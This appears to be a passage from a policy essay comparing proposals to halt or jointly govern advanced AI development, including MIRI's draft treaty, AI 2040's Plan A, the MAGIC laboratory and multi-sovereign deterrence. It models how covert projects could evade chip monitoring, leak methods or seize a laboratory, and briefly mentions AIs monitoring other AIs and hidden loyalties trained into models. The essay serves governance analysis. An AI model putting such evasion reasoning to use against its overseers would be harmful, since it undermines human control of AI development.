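Better methods are the main technical threat to the draft, because all its limits count operations or chips. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of k each year, the time until a capability that costs C operations today costs only T is

t = ln(C / T) / ln(k)

A capability that requires 10²⁴ FLOP to train today will escape monitoring once it requires only 10²², because nobody has to report a run of that size and sixteen H100s can finish it in about a week. If the compute required falls by a factor of three each year, this will take 4.2 years.

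The threefold rate comes from a 2024 study in which Ho and colleagues analysed hundreds of earlier language models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also relies on a 2024 study and gives a range of two to six times a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) directly compared older models with later ones that matched them using less compute, and found rates from twofold to 400-fold a year, with a median of about tenfold. It had few such pairs to compare and treats the method as quite unreliable. Rates of 16 and 60 fall within that range and show what a much faster trend would mean.

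| Yearly fall in compute needed | Basis | Years from 10²⁴ to 10²² FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | low end in *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 6.6 |
| 3 times | the historical estimate | 4.2 |
| 6 times | high end in *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 2.6 |
| 10 times | median in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 2.0 |
| 16 times | illustration | 1.7 |
| 60 times | illustration | 1.1 |

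Chips also become cheaper. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that computing power per dollar grows by a factor of about 1.3 a year. Together with the threefold rate, that cuts the price of a given capability a hundredfold in 3.4 years.

Scher and colleagues believe that models trained with 10²⁴ FLOP are safe with current methods, so the dangerous level is presumably much higher, and a small hidden project would presumably need more than four years to build superintelligence. Suppose the dangerous level is 10²⁷ FLOP today. If it falls threefold a year, it would reach 10²⁴ after 6.3 years, and sixteen undeclared chips could then complete the training in another two. That adds up to a little over eight years, but the halt might have to last decades.

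The Technical Body could lower the limits as methods improved. If methods improved threefold each year, the sixteen-chip limit would have to drop to about five chips after one year, two after two years, and less than one after three. MIRI estimates that an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most home computers, so the limit would reach those computers within about five years. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer machines, and they think it would be wrong to try.

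This is why Scher and colleagues want to ban research as well as large training runs, though they say restricting research is normally a bad idea. The ban covers better methods for training general-purpose AI, ways to spread a training run over many small sites, and the design of more efficient AI chips. It does not cover work on particular applications such as medical diagnosis. They fear sudden jumps in efficiency even more than the steady trend. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed about sevenfold at once, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. Another jump like that could make the chip limits ineffective before anyone revised them, and so could a kind of AI that needs few chips.

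A country that has not joined the agreement is not bound by this ban, so its researchers may keep improving AI methods. Only the parties and their people have a duty not to assist them. MIRI admits that better methods could eventually cancel the coalition's advantage in chips, but expects this to take a country with little compute many years.

Some evidence supports that expectation. The estimate by Ho and colleagues implies that methods became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) removed well-known improvements from a small model one at a time and could account for less than a tenfold gain. They argue that most of the rest came from changes that help more as compute increases. The transformer needed about 8 times less compute than the older design it replaced to reach a modest level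 of performance, and 29 times less to reach a better level. If that pattern is general, a country with few chips gains much less from new methods than the average figures would imply, and a chip embargo also slows its research.

Relying on this for decades would be rash. Gundlach and colleagues had to extrapolate from small transformers, the largest of which had 29 million adjustable numbers, thousands of times fewer than today's leading models have. They also studied only the first stage of training. Past improvements came from people who could expect more chips every year, but researchers in a holdout under embargo would be looking for methods that work with very few chips, and nobody knows what they would find.

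Even if AI methods stop improving, a growing stock of chips shortens the warning time, as in Gan's model. In his main example, after about 19 months the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than the pause is worth to the two countries. The draft partly addresses this by letting the council cap yearly production of AI chips. Scher and colleagues also considered scrapping the existing chips and the chip factories, after which a country that broke away might need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided against it so that people could keep using present-day AI.

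### How the halt would end

The draft has no expiry date, but Scher and colleagues suggest that lifting the restrictions might require years of demonstrated success in alignment research, agreement among experts that the methods work, strong controls on misuse, and a "globally-monitored AI development project that proceeds with due caution". Yudkowsky and Soares reject a joint project under present conditions, but Scher and colleagues propose one as a way out of the ban once somebody knows how to do the work safely. The parties would review the agreement every three years, but only the council could change it. Either the United States or China could therefore block a relaxation, and the two together could end the halt over everyone else's objections.

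These conditions are vague, and other treaties offer little help in making them more specific. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examined arms control and environmental agreements and found none with specific criteria for ending once its purpose had been achieved. Most only regulate how a dissatisfied state may leave. Every criterion Finke considers for AI could be exploited. If the parties waited for a period without AI accidents, anyone who wanted the halt to continue could cause one. If they waited for a global development project, any state whose membership they required could prolong the halt by refusing to join.

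Finke would therefore postpone the decision. The halt would run for five years while a new organisation worked out the conditions for relaxing it. If the parties couldn't agree on them by then, they could extend the halt by two years or let it end. A five-year halt is much easier to enforce against outsiders than a twenty-year one, because with the values used earlier they have to stay below 30% of frontier pace rather than 7.5%. But the parties would set the end date before anyone knew how long safe work would take, and the halt might end before the work was finished.

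Holdouts also affect how much notice a party should give before withdrawing. Finke assumes that the NATO countries and China sign and that some weaker states remain outside. One of these states might acquire enough chips to catch up and start building a data centre. The fastest construction so far has taken about four months, so Finke recommends four months' notice to let the parties leave in time to stay ahead. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, they would have to wait a year and give up their chips. The shorter period makes sense for a government that mainly fears being overtaken. But a government that expects superintelligence to kill everybody, whoever builds it, would gain nothing by leaving to win the race and would do better to stop the holdout. Finke would drop the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of catching up.

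Finke assumes that when the halt ends and a global development project begins, everyone outside the project stays under the original limits. The parties would therefore still have to keep chips from holdouts and search for hidden clusters until the project finished.

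## AI 2040's Plan A: slow development under shared inspection

Finke's global development project would begin only after a halt had ended. In *AI 2040*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, the United States and China instead keep developing AI during the agreement, slowly and under each other's inspection. The AI Futures Project is a small forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and is best known for *AI 2027*, an earlier scenario of a race to superintelligence. *AI 2040* follows, year by year, a policy that the group calls Plan A and offers as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the two governments delay superintelligence until 2040, when it would have arrived in 2030 without their action.

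Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, explains its ground rules in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). In the scenario, the American government makes only good decisions, while every other country follows its own interests and cheats when that serves them.

### What the parties do

The two governments first take joint control of the supply of new chips and locate the existing ones. They then move almost all of them into licensed data centres, where the other side's auditors check that monitoring equipment is in place and that nobody has tampered with it. Alexander thinks this equipment would take a year or two to get ready.

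Under Plan A, companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek keep training their own models, and each government regulates its own companies, so the countries cooperate without sharing a laboratory. A ceiling limits how capable the models may be, and both governments raise it at the same time and rate. In the mid-2030s they hold it at about the level of the most brilliant humans. Huge numbers of these AIs then work on alignment inside guarded buildings, while AIs from other companies and countries watch them for signs of misbehaviour.

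Other countries join later as observers with little voting power. They follow the rules and in return get data centres on their territory, use of the AIs and a share of the wealth. Alexander doesn't think their membership is strictly necessary, because no other country can do much with AI alone. Still, the offer is far better than the one in MIRI's draft. According to Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, a critique by Tom Davidson, countries other than the United States and China go from 12% of the world's computing capacity before the deal to 45% in 2040. A holdout would miss out on those chips but little else, since anyone in the world can use the AIs and the research behind them is public.

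AI 2040 keeps raising the ceiling because it doesn't expect the agreement to last. Alexander points out that New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in 2026. Better methods and cheaper chips would eventually let someone train a dangerous AI on a university's equipment, and inspectors couldn't search every university. Someone may also have hidden chips from the start. He concludes that the parties have a decade or two to finish the work.

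### How much a cheat could hide

Alexander reports that AI 2040 expects 98.5% of existing chips to be traced, by much the same means as in MIRI's draft. He then writes that the United States could audit at least 98.5% of China's chips, which doesn't follow, because AI 2040's estimate concerns the world's chips. It considers a competent Chinese effort to divert chips, starting a year before the deal, and gives an 80% range of 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI computing capacity for what that effort could obtain undetected. The untraced 1.5% is therefore close to the top of that range. By Davidson's figures, China has only 8% of the world's capacity before the deal, so 1.4% of the world's capacity would be more than a sixth of China's.

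In the scenario, the world has computing capacity equal to about 200 million H100 chips at the start of 2029, and about half of it is used for AI research. Estimates of a covert project's capacity at that point range from 200,000 to 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a median of 1.5 million before allowing for the chance of discovery. One branch of the scenario follows a Chinese covert project with 500,000.

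Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) provides an outside check on these numbers. It estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000, or about a third of China's computing capacity. These chips may still be easy for inspectors to find, and they will be old by 2030. But smugglers apparently moved more than 500,000 H100-equivalents before any treaty gave a government reason to hide them, so the branch's numbers for what a cheat could get are not exaggerated.

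The authors think a covert project would be slow because it would have so few chips. Davidson reports their rule of thumb that ten times the compute makes an intelligence explosion, in which AIs rapidly develop their own successors, about five times as fast. Applied in reverse, the rule gives a lead time of

L = d × (F / C)^0.7

where F is the number of chips that did research before the deal, C is the number the covert project has, and d is again the years of frontier-pace work left before the dangerous level. A project inside a party has no lag, so g drops out. The table takes F as 100 million and d as one year.

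| Chips in the covert project | Share of world total | Years to the dangerous level |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 0.1% | 77 |
| 500,000 | 0.25% | 41 |
| 1.5 million | 0.75% | 19 |
| 2.8 million | 1.4% | 12 |

The last row is consistent with Alexander's report that a covert project would take "somewhere north of a decade". The table doesn't account for the project's chips wearing out while the parties control the supply of new ones, which would slow it further. AI 2040 also predicts that lie detectors and better monitoring would have exposed any covert project by 2040, though that relies on technology nobody has yet. However, the rule describes research done by AIs, so a small project in which people do most of the thinking may depend less on chips and be faster than the table implies.

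### Why the authors would rather continue than stop

AI 2040 calls a full stop Plan S. It bans AI research that needs a lot of compute, much as MIRI's draft does, and in the scenario the world tries it for about six months in 2029. A stop is easier to check than Plan A, since inspectors can count chips and visit buildings without reading anyone's code. The main argument against a stop is that the agreement would eventually break down and the race would resume where it left off.

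Kokotajlo adds that a covert project with 100,000 chips would gain little in Plan A but might gain a great deal in Plan S. He imagines that in 2040, talks on restarting AI development are getting nowhere, while a covert project has made its methods ten or a hundred times more efficient and is a few years from automating AI research.

This makes sense once the project's speed is set beside that of the parties. In Plan A they spread the last year of frontier-pace work over about ten years, so they move at 10% of the old pace. By the authors' rule, a project with 100,000 chips moves at less than 1%. The public models pull away from it immediately, and its owner never has an AI that others lack. In Plan S the parties don't move at all, so the same project has the best AI in the world as soon as it makes any improvement. (Kokotajlo's story has it close to superintelligence within twenty years,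 far sooner than the rule would give, so he must think small projects can do better than the rule.)

Continued work also shortens the time that outsiders have to stay slow. If ten years of supervised development produce a safe superintelligence, every covert project must stay below 10% of frontier pace. Some supporters of a full stop want at least 25 years, which lowers the limit to 4%, and Yudkowsky and Soares's figure of 80 years lowers it to 1.25%. The same rule converts these limits on pace into limits on chips.

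| Policy | Years needed | Hidden chips it can tolerate | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 10 | 3.7 million | 1.9% |
| Full stop | 25 | 1 million | 0.5% |
| Full stop | 80 | 190,000 | 0.1% |

Plan A can therefore tolerate everything in the authors' range, while an eighty-year stop can tolerate almost none of it. This is the best argument for permitting development inside the zone, but it assumes that AIs as capable as human geniuses can finish the safe work in ten years. Yudkowsky and Soares would deny that, and if they are right, Plan A needs the same coverage as a long stop.

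The result also depends on d, the amount of frontier-pace work remaining when the deal starts. If d is only half a year, Plan A can tolerate 1.4 million hidden chips, slightly fewer than the authors' median. Kokotajlo accepts the point and wants the deal as early as possible, because covert projects become much more worrying once AI is automating AI research.

Meanwhile, the parties' own research brings them closer to superintelligence. Halfway through Plan A, they have done half of the remaining work. A covert project with 500,000 chips that steals their latest model at that point needs 20 more years instead of 41. In Plan S, there would be no newer model to steal.

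Some critics would go further than Plan S and destroy the factories and machines that make advanced chips. They doubt that a government would risk a covert AI project after agreeing to something so drastic, and they expect spies to find one if it did. A covert project's AI would also have few chips and robots to use, whereas under Plan A it could plan to seize enormous data centres and an automated economy. Kokotajlo thinks dismantling the chip industry might be as good as Plan A or better, and isn't sure which.

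### Publishing the research

Plan A makes almost all AI research public, including code and experimental results, but model weights and some training data stay in the research data centres. To protect them, the plan limits all data leaving a research site to about one megabyte a second and copies it to a public archive. At that rate, a model with a trillion parameters, stored at a byte each, could be stolen in about twelve days if nobody noticed. Alexander says the theft would take decades, which is true only of very large models.

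AI 2040 acknowledges that publication helps covert projects. It very roughly estimates that 67% of new methods would reach such projects under full publication, 47% if the work stayed inside a secure site with auditors watching and researchers going home from time to time, and 14% if the researchers couldn't leave. It still favors publication because it considers bad regulation a greater danger than covert projects. If only companies and a few officials can see the evidence, the officials have to rely on experts with a stake in the answer. Publication lets independent researchers look for mistakes and makes it harder for a company to train hidden loyalties into a model. It also gives companies much less reason to look for dangerous new methods, since they can't keep them from competitors.

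How much the leaks matter depends on how the parties make progress. Let p be their pace as a fraction of frontier pace, a the share of their progress that comes from new methods, and ℓ the share of those methods that leaks. A covert project that moves at pace r on its own then arrives after

L = d / (r + a × ℓ × p)

The table applies this to a project with 500,000 chips while the parties move at 10% of frontier pace.

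| Access to the research | Share that leaks | Lead time if a quarter of progress comes from methods | Lead time if all of it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 67% | 24 years | 11 years |
| Secure site, researchers may go home | 47% | 28 years | 14 years |
| Secure site, researchers may not leave | 14% | 36 years | 26 years |

With public research, cutting new methods' share of AI improvement from all of it to a quarter gains 13 years, about as much as locking the researchers in. AI 2040's Plan A replies to the objection in essentially this way. The two governments would slow the search for better methods and get most of the improvement from larger training runs, because a covert project can learn methods from published papers but would still have to obtain the chips. Where companies improve their methods, regulators would steer them towards ones that are hard to copy, such as large collections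 of training exercises or software that runs well only on particular hardware.

The scenario still seems to assume a fair amount of leakage. One reader calculated that its covert project reaches superintelligence in about 2044, about 14 years after the pause takes full effect. Without leaks, the rule would give 41 years.

Planners can prepare for a steady leak but not for a sudden discovery. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, expects the decisive step to come from people experimenting with small models and publishing what they find. He thinks tens of thousands of groups around the world could then build superintelligence. AI 2040 acknowledges that a new kind of AI would reach covert projects at once and that nobody could take it back. It says such a discovery is unlikely to work with little compute. Past progress mostly supports this view, since many of the largest gains have appeared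 only at scale.

Critics who take the danger more seriously want to restrict the ideas themselves. One proposal would limit the research to people with a security clearance and make it a crime for them to pass on what they learn, as American law already does for parts of nuclear and radar technology. The critics note that Google published the transformer's design, which competitors then used to build their own models. Kokotajlo is open to such limits if governments want them, but worries they would keep the public from judging whether AI is safe.

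Chinese and American officials would work in each other's laboratories, so both governments would learn of any efficient method for building superintelligence found there, and each could use it in secret. Limiting publication would be very valuable because it would keep the method from thousands of other groups, but it would not stop these two states, which are the best able to hide a project.

### The danger of a larger stock of chips

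The parties create a different danger by relying on chips instead of methods. In Plan A, the world's computing capacity grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. Davidson compares this to stacking dry tinder inside a city while holding back a fire. Under AI 2040's rule, an intelligence explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. Anyone who broke the agreement could also use every published method that the parties had banned.

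This reverses part of the earlier result. Chips hidden in 2030 matter less each year because the parties' own stock outgrows them, but newly made chips matter more. After a hundredfold increase, 1% of the chips in 2033 would equal the entire world stock of 2030, so a party that diverted 1% could resume research at the old frontier pace. To prevent that, auditors in the factories have to account for well over 99% of the chips that leave every year.

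Davidson leans towards the opposite policy, at least at first. The parties would stop making more chips and advance slowly through better methods. If this went badly, they could add chips later, whereas nobody would want to destroy expensive data centres once they were built. His version would be safer if the agreement collapsed, but worse at containing covert projects, because methods can leak and chips can't. He acknowledges that AIs built with more compute are also likely to be safer than smaller ones whose reasoning nobody can read.

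### Whether the parties would stay

Plan A relies mainly on a mutual threat to give each country a reason to keep the agreement, because inspection can only reveal violations. The United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and the chips there would stop working unless China kept sending them encrypted permission. China would put its data centres in Canada on the same terms. If either country cheated, the other could destroy the cheater's computing capacity but would lose its own.

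Davidson doubts that a government would carry out the threat. Suppose the United States starts a secret project and China finds out. By 2040 China has more than half as much computing capacity as the United States. But if both sides lose their data centres, they fall back on chips in storage, and the United States has ten times as many of those as China. Carrying out the threat would wreck China's own economy and probably reduce its chance of winning the race that followed. China would do it only if it feared superintelligence more than defeat, and a new leader might not. The arrangement gets harder when a third power catches up, because the United States might then have to rely on China to destroy Europe's data centres.

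China has a stronger incentive to join than the United States. Alexander expects China to agree because it is losing the race and would welcome an enforced tie. But an American president would have to give up most of a tenfold lead in chips, and all of the lead in methods, for a promise that may not last. If the agreement failed, China would be much closer to the United States in AI than before. Davidson considers this a serious drawback of a plan he otherwise finds sensible.

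Another criticism is that the parties would have no way to settle disagreements. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* calls the plan only half a deal because it covers watching chips and threatening data centres at length but includes no decision procedures. The governments would have to decide repeatedly how far to raise the ceiling and which methods to ban. If they couldn't agree, either might conclude that it would do better alone.

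A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement thinks politics would intervene much earlier. He argues that a government that believed superintelligence was close and this dangerous would take over the companies instead of regulating them, and that a candidate who promised to do so would beat one who offered a complicated treaty. Others fear that the plan would create a surveillance state. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* replies that the rules would cover specialised chips costing around $40,000 each, not phones and laptops. That is a fair answer as long as dangerous AI needs such chips.

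The AI Futures Project is not confident that governments will adopt Plan A. Its announcement calls it "the least bad plan we currently know of", and one co-author has written that it probably won't happen, because it depends on the American government deciding to change course. Kokotajlo has already changed his mind about how likely policymakers are to adopt it, according to Lawfare's podcast on AI policy.

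## A single joint laboratory with a ban on all others

Plan A lets the AI companies keep operating under the supervision of two governments. The alternative is to close their advanced projects and allow only one international laboratory to continue the work, much as the United States proposed for atomic energy in 1946. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) describes such a laboratory for AI. Its proposal comes closest to what Yudkowsky and Soares mean by a collaboration with a ban everywhere else. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a loose term for AI that outperforms people at most valuable work, and some people use it to mean superintelligence.

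### How MAGIC would work

Only MAGIC could train models with more than a set amount of compute. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest 10²⁴ FLOP, the same limit as in MIRI's draft. That was about the compute used to train ChatGPT in 2023, according to Miotti's companion paper, *Taking control* (2023). Companies have since trained many larger models, so the cap would now forbid them to repeat some of their own training runs.

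The staff would start from models about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-4 and try to match those abilities with designs whose limits they could prove. If they succeeded, they would move slowly to stronger models. If they couldn't prove a design safe, they would stop building and wait for a breakthrough.

The laboratory's scientists would work in one of the most heavily guarded buildings on Earth, on computers with no connection to the internet. Each group would know only its own part of the work, and security officers would check their backgrounds and monitor their private lives. Anyone who disclosed secrets could go to prison, and non-compete clauses would stop scientists from doing similar work after they left. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest a neutral host such as Singapore. They also consider a network of fewer than ten laboratories, which would allow more variety in the research but would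 be harder to secure.

All member states would share the results. Hausenloy and colleagues expect these to be scientific and medical discoveries from AI built for narrow tasks at first, and later the profits from general-purpose systems. Any state could join, but for security reasons only a few people from carefully chosen backgrounds would see the most advanced research.

Member governments would order cloud companies, which rent out computing power over the internet, to block everyone else's training runs above the cap. Most AI companies used these providers, which already tracked the size of the jobs they ran. Members would also keep a directory of advanced chips and refuse to export chips, designs or chipmaking equipment to non-members or members that broke the rules. This looked manageable in 2023, because Lennart Heim, who studies computing power and AI policy, had estimated that fewer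 than 100 organisations, and probably about 30, could gather enough chips to train a leading model.

Miotti adds a lower threshold, above which a company would have to show evidence that a model would be safe before training it. He also wants governments to be able to halt any training run or withdraw any model in an emergency, and to practise doing so, for example by having OpenAI take ChatGPT offline for a few minutes.

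These measures would work well against a company that rents its computers from a cooperative provider, but less well against a government that hides a project in its own data centre. Hausenloy and colleagues leave members to verify each other's compliance and suggest nuclear inspections as a model, but don't work out the details. Against non-members, Miotti proposes only export controls, sanctions and other ordinary diplomacy, while MIRI's draft allows sabotage and air strikes.

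Miotti hoped that most of the major AI powers would sign a treaty within a year of the British AI safety summit of November 2023, but they didn't. He had drafted one himself, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), which would limit compute worldwide and prepare for an international organisation. A year later, *A Narrow Path* (Miotti, davekasten and Tolga, 2024) put more weight on the ban. Its plan begins with measures to prevent superintelligence for twenty years, then sets up international institutions to keep those measures from collapsing, and only then turns to the science of powerful AI under human control. The plan still includes a joint laboratory, called GUARD, but Miotti now seems closer to the supporters of a long halt than he was in 2023.

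### What a laboratory adds to a ban

A single laboratory has no competitors, so it can choose safer designs without falling behind. Such designs usually perform worse or take longer to develop, so a company in a race risks falling behind if it chooses them. If the members of MAGIC own the results together, none of them falls behind another by being careful. Plan A reduces the pressure to race with a shared ceiling, but its companies still compete below it.

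The laboratory also gives states a better reason to join. Under MIRI's draft, a country that signs gets supervised chips and technical help. MAGIC also offers it a share in the laboratory's discoveries. But the offer would be weakest at the beginning, when states were deciding whether to sign. The first benefits would be discoveries such as new medicines, which cost almost nothing to share and would be hard to keep from non-members for long. Access to powerful general-purpose models would be easier to withhold, but those models would come much later, if at all.

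As in Plan A, continued research might also keep the members ahead of a slow violator, and the laboratory could use its stronger models to prepare defences. It might finish the safe work sooner, since researchers can test ideas on real models, and the parties could then police outsiders less strictly. But methods that leaked from the laboratory would speed up the outsiders, so halving the time needed for safe work helps only if the leaks less than double the outsiders' pace.

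### What could leave the building

Some of the most dangerous leaks would come from safety research. Hausenloy and colleagues want smaller models to match the abilities of today's models, because people can't see how large models work inside and a smaller one leaves less to understand. They warn that anyone who applied the same technique to the largest models could make them much more capable. At the historical rate of improvement, a technique that cut the compute needed tenfold would give outsiders about two years of progress at once. MIRI's draft bans this kind of research for everyone, but MAGIC would hire some of the world's best researchers to do it.

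Hausenloy and colleagues would check all research before sharing it, even with scientists from member states. They cite the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs and employed about 130,000 people at its peak, as evidence that a large project can keep secrets. This is a bad example because, although the project stayed hidden from the public, the physicist Klaus Fuchs and others passed its secrets to the Soviet Union, whose first bomb, tested in 1949, closely followed an American design.

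Researchers can also leave with what they know. Prison sentences and non-compete clauses would discourage someone who planned to stay in a member state, but a government outside the agreement could offer money and protection. In a long halt, the few hundred people who know how to build the best models would gradually retire or get out of practice. A joint laboratory would keep their skills current and train their successors, so outside governments would always have skilled people to recruit.

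A member state might even seize the laboratory. Suppose reaching the dangerous level takes one year of work at frontier pace, and the staff have done half of it. A thief who copies the latest model but works at a twentieth of that pace still needs ten years to reach that level. A government that seizes the building also gets the chips and may be able to keep some of the staff. If those chips can support work at full frontier pace, the government needs six months.

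A seizure would be much less dangerous if the members gave the laboratory only enough chips to work at a twentieth of frontier pace. Whoever seized it would then also need ten years, unless they could add chips of their own. Hausenloy and colleagues don't specify how much hardware MAGIC would have. A neutral host would be less likely to seize the laboratory, but a country the size of Singapore could do little to stop a great power from seizing it.

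### Yudkowsky and Soares's objection

Yudkowsky and Soares object to a joint laboratory even if nothing leaks and nobody breaks the ban. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* compares it to a group of alchemists, who can't turn lead into gold whether they work together or alone. They argue that nobody knows how to build superintelligence safely, so even a plan that all the experts agreed on would fail.

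A supporter could reply that missing knowledge is a reason to do research, and that alchemists' experiments did contribute to chemistry. But alchemists could fail for centuries and keep experimenting, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares expect the first failure with superintelligence to kill everybody. The laboratory would therefore have to learn from models too weak to be dangerous and rely on the lessons holding for stronger ones. Whether they would hold is the main technical disagreement, and bringing all the researchers together doesn't resolve it.

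Yudkowsky and Soares also distrust the institution, whose leaders might come to see approving research as their job. Those leaders would have to refuse thousands of proposals over several decades while confident scientists promised them a cure for cancer, and one wrong approval could be fatal. Yudkowsky and Soares admit they know less about bureaucracies than about AI, and they argue mainly from two disasters in 1986. By their account, the Chernobyl operators went ahead with a safety test that had already been aborted three times. NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger after three delays. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that people can tolerate only about three delays.

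Their own notes don't support such a precise rule. According to the notes, the Chernobyl staff attempted the test in 1982, 1984 and 1985, which is different from calling it off. The count for Challenger omits another postponement, about a month before the launch, caused by delays to a different mission. That mission, flown by Columbia in January 1986, was delayed more than three times and landed safely. Anyone who looks only at disasters will miss the managers who kept waiting instead of losing patience.

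The examples support the broader point that an institution can rush without a competitor. The Chernobyl operators weren't racing another power station, and much of the pressure on NASA came from its own launch schedule. A monopoly would therefore not stop MAGIC from rushing. But according to the notes, the Chernobyl operators expected to lose their jobs if they failed to run the test. If that fear was why they rushed, a possible remedy is to protect decision-makers who stop work and penalize those who approve dangerous work.

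Supporters of MAGIC can also point out that its staff would need proof of safety before building anything stronger. The rule is good in principle, but Miotti concedes that experts don't yet know how to show that an advanced AI is safe. If MAGIC followed the rule strictly, it might go many years without training a stronger model, and the arrangement would then be much like a halt with a research staff. Yudkowsky and Soares would expect the staff to grow restless and the leaders to accept weaker proof.

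The best reply is to give the power to stop the research to people who don't run it. *AGI governance through multi-sovereign deterrence*, a draft on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes this as the Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy. An international organisation would supervise the research, but a large enough minority of member states could vote to pause it against the organisation's wishes. Stopping the research would then no longer depend on one director's courage, though the draft doesn't answer Yudkowsky and Soares directly.

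A second check can make a large difference. Suppose that over several decades the researchers submit 1,000 proposals that would each end in catastrophe, and the organisation wrongly approves one in a thousand. The chance that it refuses them all is

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

If the member states then stop nine out of ten of the organisation's mistakes, the chance rises to about 90%. These rates are invented, and the calculation assumes that the mistakes are independent. In practice the governments would want the same cures and hear the same assurances as the organisation, so they would tend to make the same mistakes.

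A full halt would have this problem too. Under MIRI's draft, officials would for decades have to refuse requests to relax the limits, probably from an impatient public and companies that had lost business. They would be under less pressure than the directors of MAGIC, though, because they wouldn't have a staff who were eager to begin and already had the equipment.

### A partnership without a ban

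Other proposals for joint development leave out the ban. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, November 2025), published by a research group at Oxford, urges mid-sized economies to build leading models together. (Adrien Abecassis, of the Paris Peace Forum, is not the Abecassis who worked on MIRI's draft.) The paper calls these economies "bridge powers", meaning countries with good researchers and some computing capacity but too little money to keep up alone. Its 29 contributors include Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner who has warned that AI could escape human control.

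According to Abecassis and colleagues, a country without its own leading models must either do without and fall behind, or depend on American or Chinese models, which the supplier can restrict or withdraw. They estimate that the most expensive training run will cost $6.6 billion by 2028 and the largest computing cluster $20.6 billion. Very few mid-sized countries could pay for a whole development programme at these prices, but a group of them might. The European Union plans five sites with more than 100,000 AI chips each by 2027.

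The case for feasibility is optimistic in places. Abecassis and colleagues note that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China, and suggest that the partnership could bring many of them home. That count includes people born in those countries who may have worked in California for decades. The partnership would also need chips sold mostly by American companies, so the US government could slow or stop it.

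Without a ban, the partnership would add a competitor. Abecassis and colleagues want it to reach the frontier and perhaps pass it, and the benefits they list include economic growth, military strength and a stronger position in negotiations. It might indirectly delay superintelligence by drawing researchers away from the leading companies or by using its bargaining power to press for limits. But delay isn't its purpose, so it would be unfair to judge it as a failed version of MAGIC. It would also be wrong to cite it as a way of building superintelligence safely.

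A partnership among the G7 countries other than the United States would matter much more if the United States and China paused without them. Abecassis and colleagues use an October 2025 count of 1,079,000 H100-equivalents in the United States and 79,000 in the other G7 countries combined. AI 2040 offers a rule of thumb for how research speed depends on chips, and by that rule 79,000 would support about 16% of the American pace. Outsiders who start half a year behind must stay below 15% to avoid reaching the dangerous level during a ten-year pause, so the other G7 countries would already have slightly too many chips. With another 500,000 H100s at the five European sites, they could work at about 65% of the American pace and reach that level in a little over two years. The rule is rough, and these countries wouldn't use every chip for research, but a two-power pause would clearly have to cover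 such a partnership.

On the other hand, one partnership would be easier to bring into an agreement than a dozen national projects. Mid-sized countries could also use their combined influence to prevent superintelligence rather than build it. *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* recommends that they make a binding agreement to do this, without waiting for the superpowers to cooperate. It argues that these countries can't win the race, and that if they allied with a superpower, they would be left hoping it respected their sovereignty after winning.

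### States shut out of the laboratory

If only one laboratory is exempt from the ban, whoever controls it could permanently hold back everyone else. Nuclear powers have tried to stop other countries from building bombs, but those countries could still develop their own medicines, industries and computers. A monopoly on superintelligence might extend to invention in general. States outside the laboratory would share its risks without any guarantee of sharing its benefits.

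Hausenloy and colleagues would write fair distribution of the benefits into the treaty. That promise is easiest to believe before the laboratory succeeds, because the laboratory still needs members to enforce the ban and supply money and chips. Afterwards, anyone who controlled a superintelligence might not need their cooperation and could ignore the treaty. A state therefore takes a risk if it gives up its own programme in return for later benefits, especially if its scientists aren't allowed inside the laboratory.

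*AGI governance through multi-sovereign deterrence* proposes giving each member some power before that point. The organisation would gather most of the world's advanced chips in a few monitored sites, far from cities, and would use advanced AI only for limited purposes, such as developing safe systems and building defences. The draft suggests that about 30% of members, acting together, should be able to switch off the chips remotely. As a last resort, states with the necessary weapons could also destroy a site without a vote. Each country would receive a quota of computing based on population and need.

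If every member of the United Nations joined and each had one vote, 58 states could stop the project. The 54 African members would need only four more votes. That would give poorer countries real influence over a project run mainly with American and Chinese chips, and it would make it harder for one or two governments to take over. But it would also let a bloc threaten to stop the work until it got a larger quota. Every stoppage would help covert projects catch up, a danger the draft itself raises against other pause proposals.

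The protection would still be unequal, because only a few countries have missiles that could reach a remote data centre. The others would have to persuade enough members to use the switch in time. Using the switch can't force anyone to share the laboratory's discoveries, but a group of small states could agree not to use it in return for a fair share of them. States that stayed outside would not have this bargaining power.

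## The Baruch Plan of 1946

Governments came closest to negotiating over such a monopoly in 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs. The American government proposed that an international authority take over all dangerous work with atomic energy and that no country do such work on its own. The Soviet Union wanted every country to ban the bomb first and settle the controls afterwards. The talks failed within the year, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

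### Why inspection would not be enough

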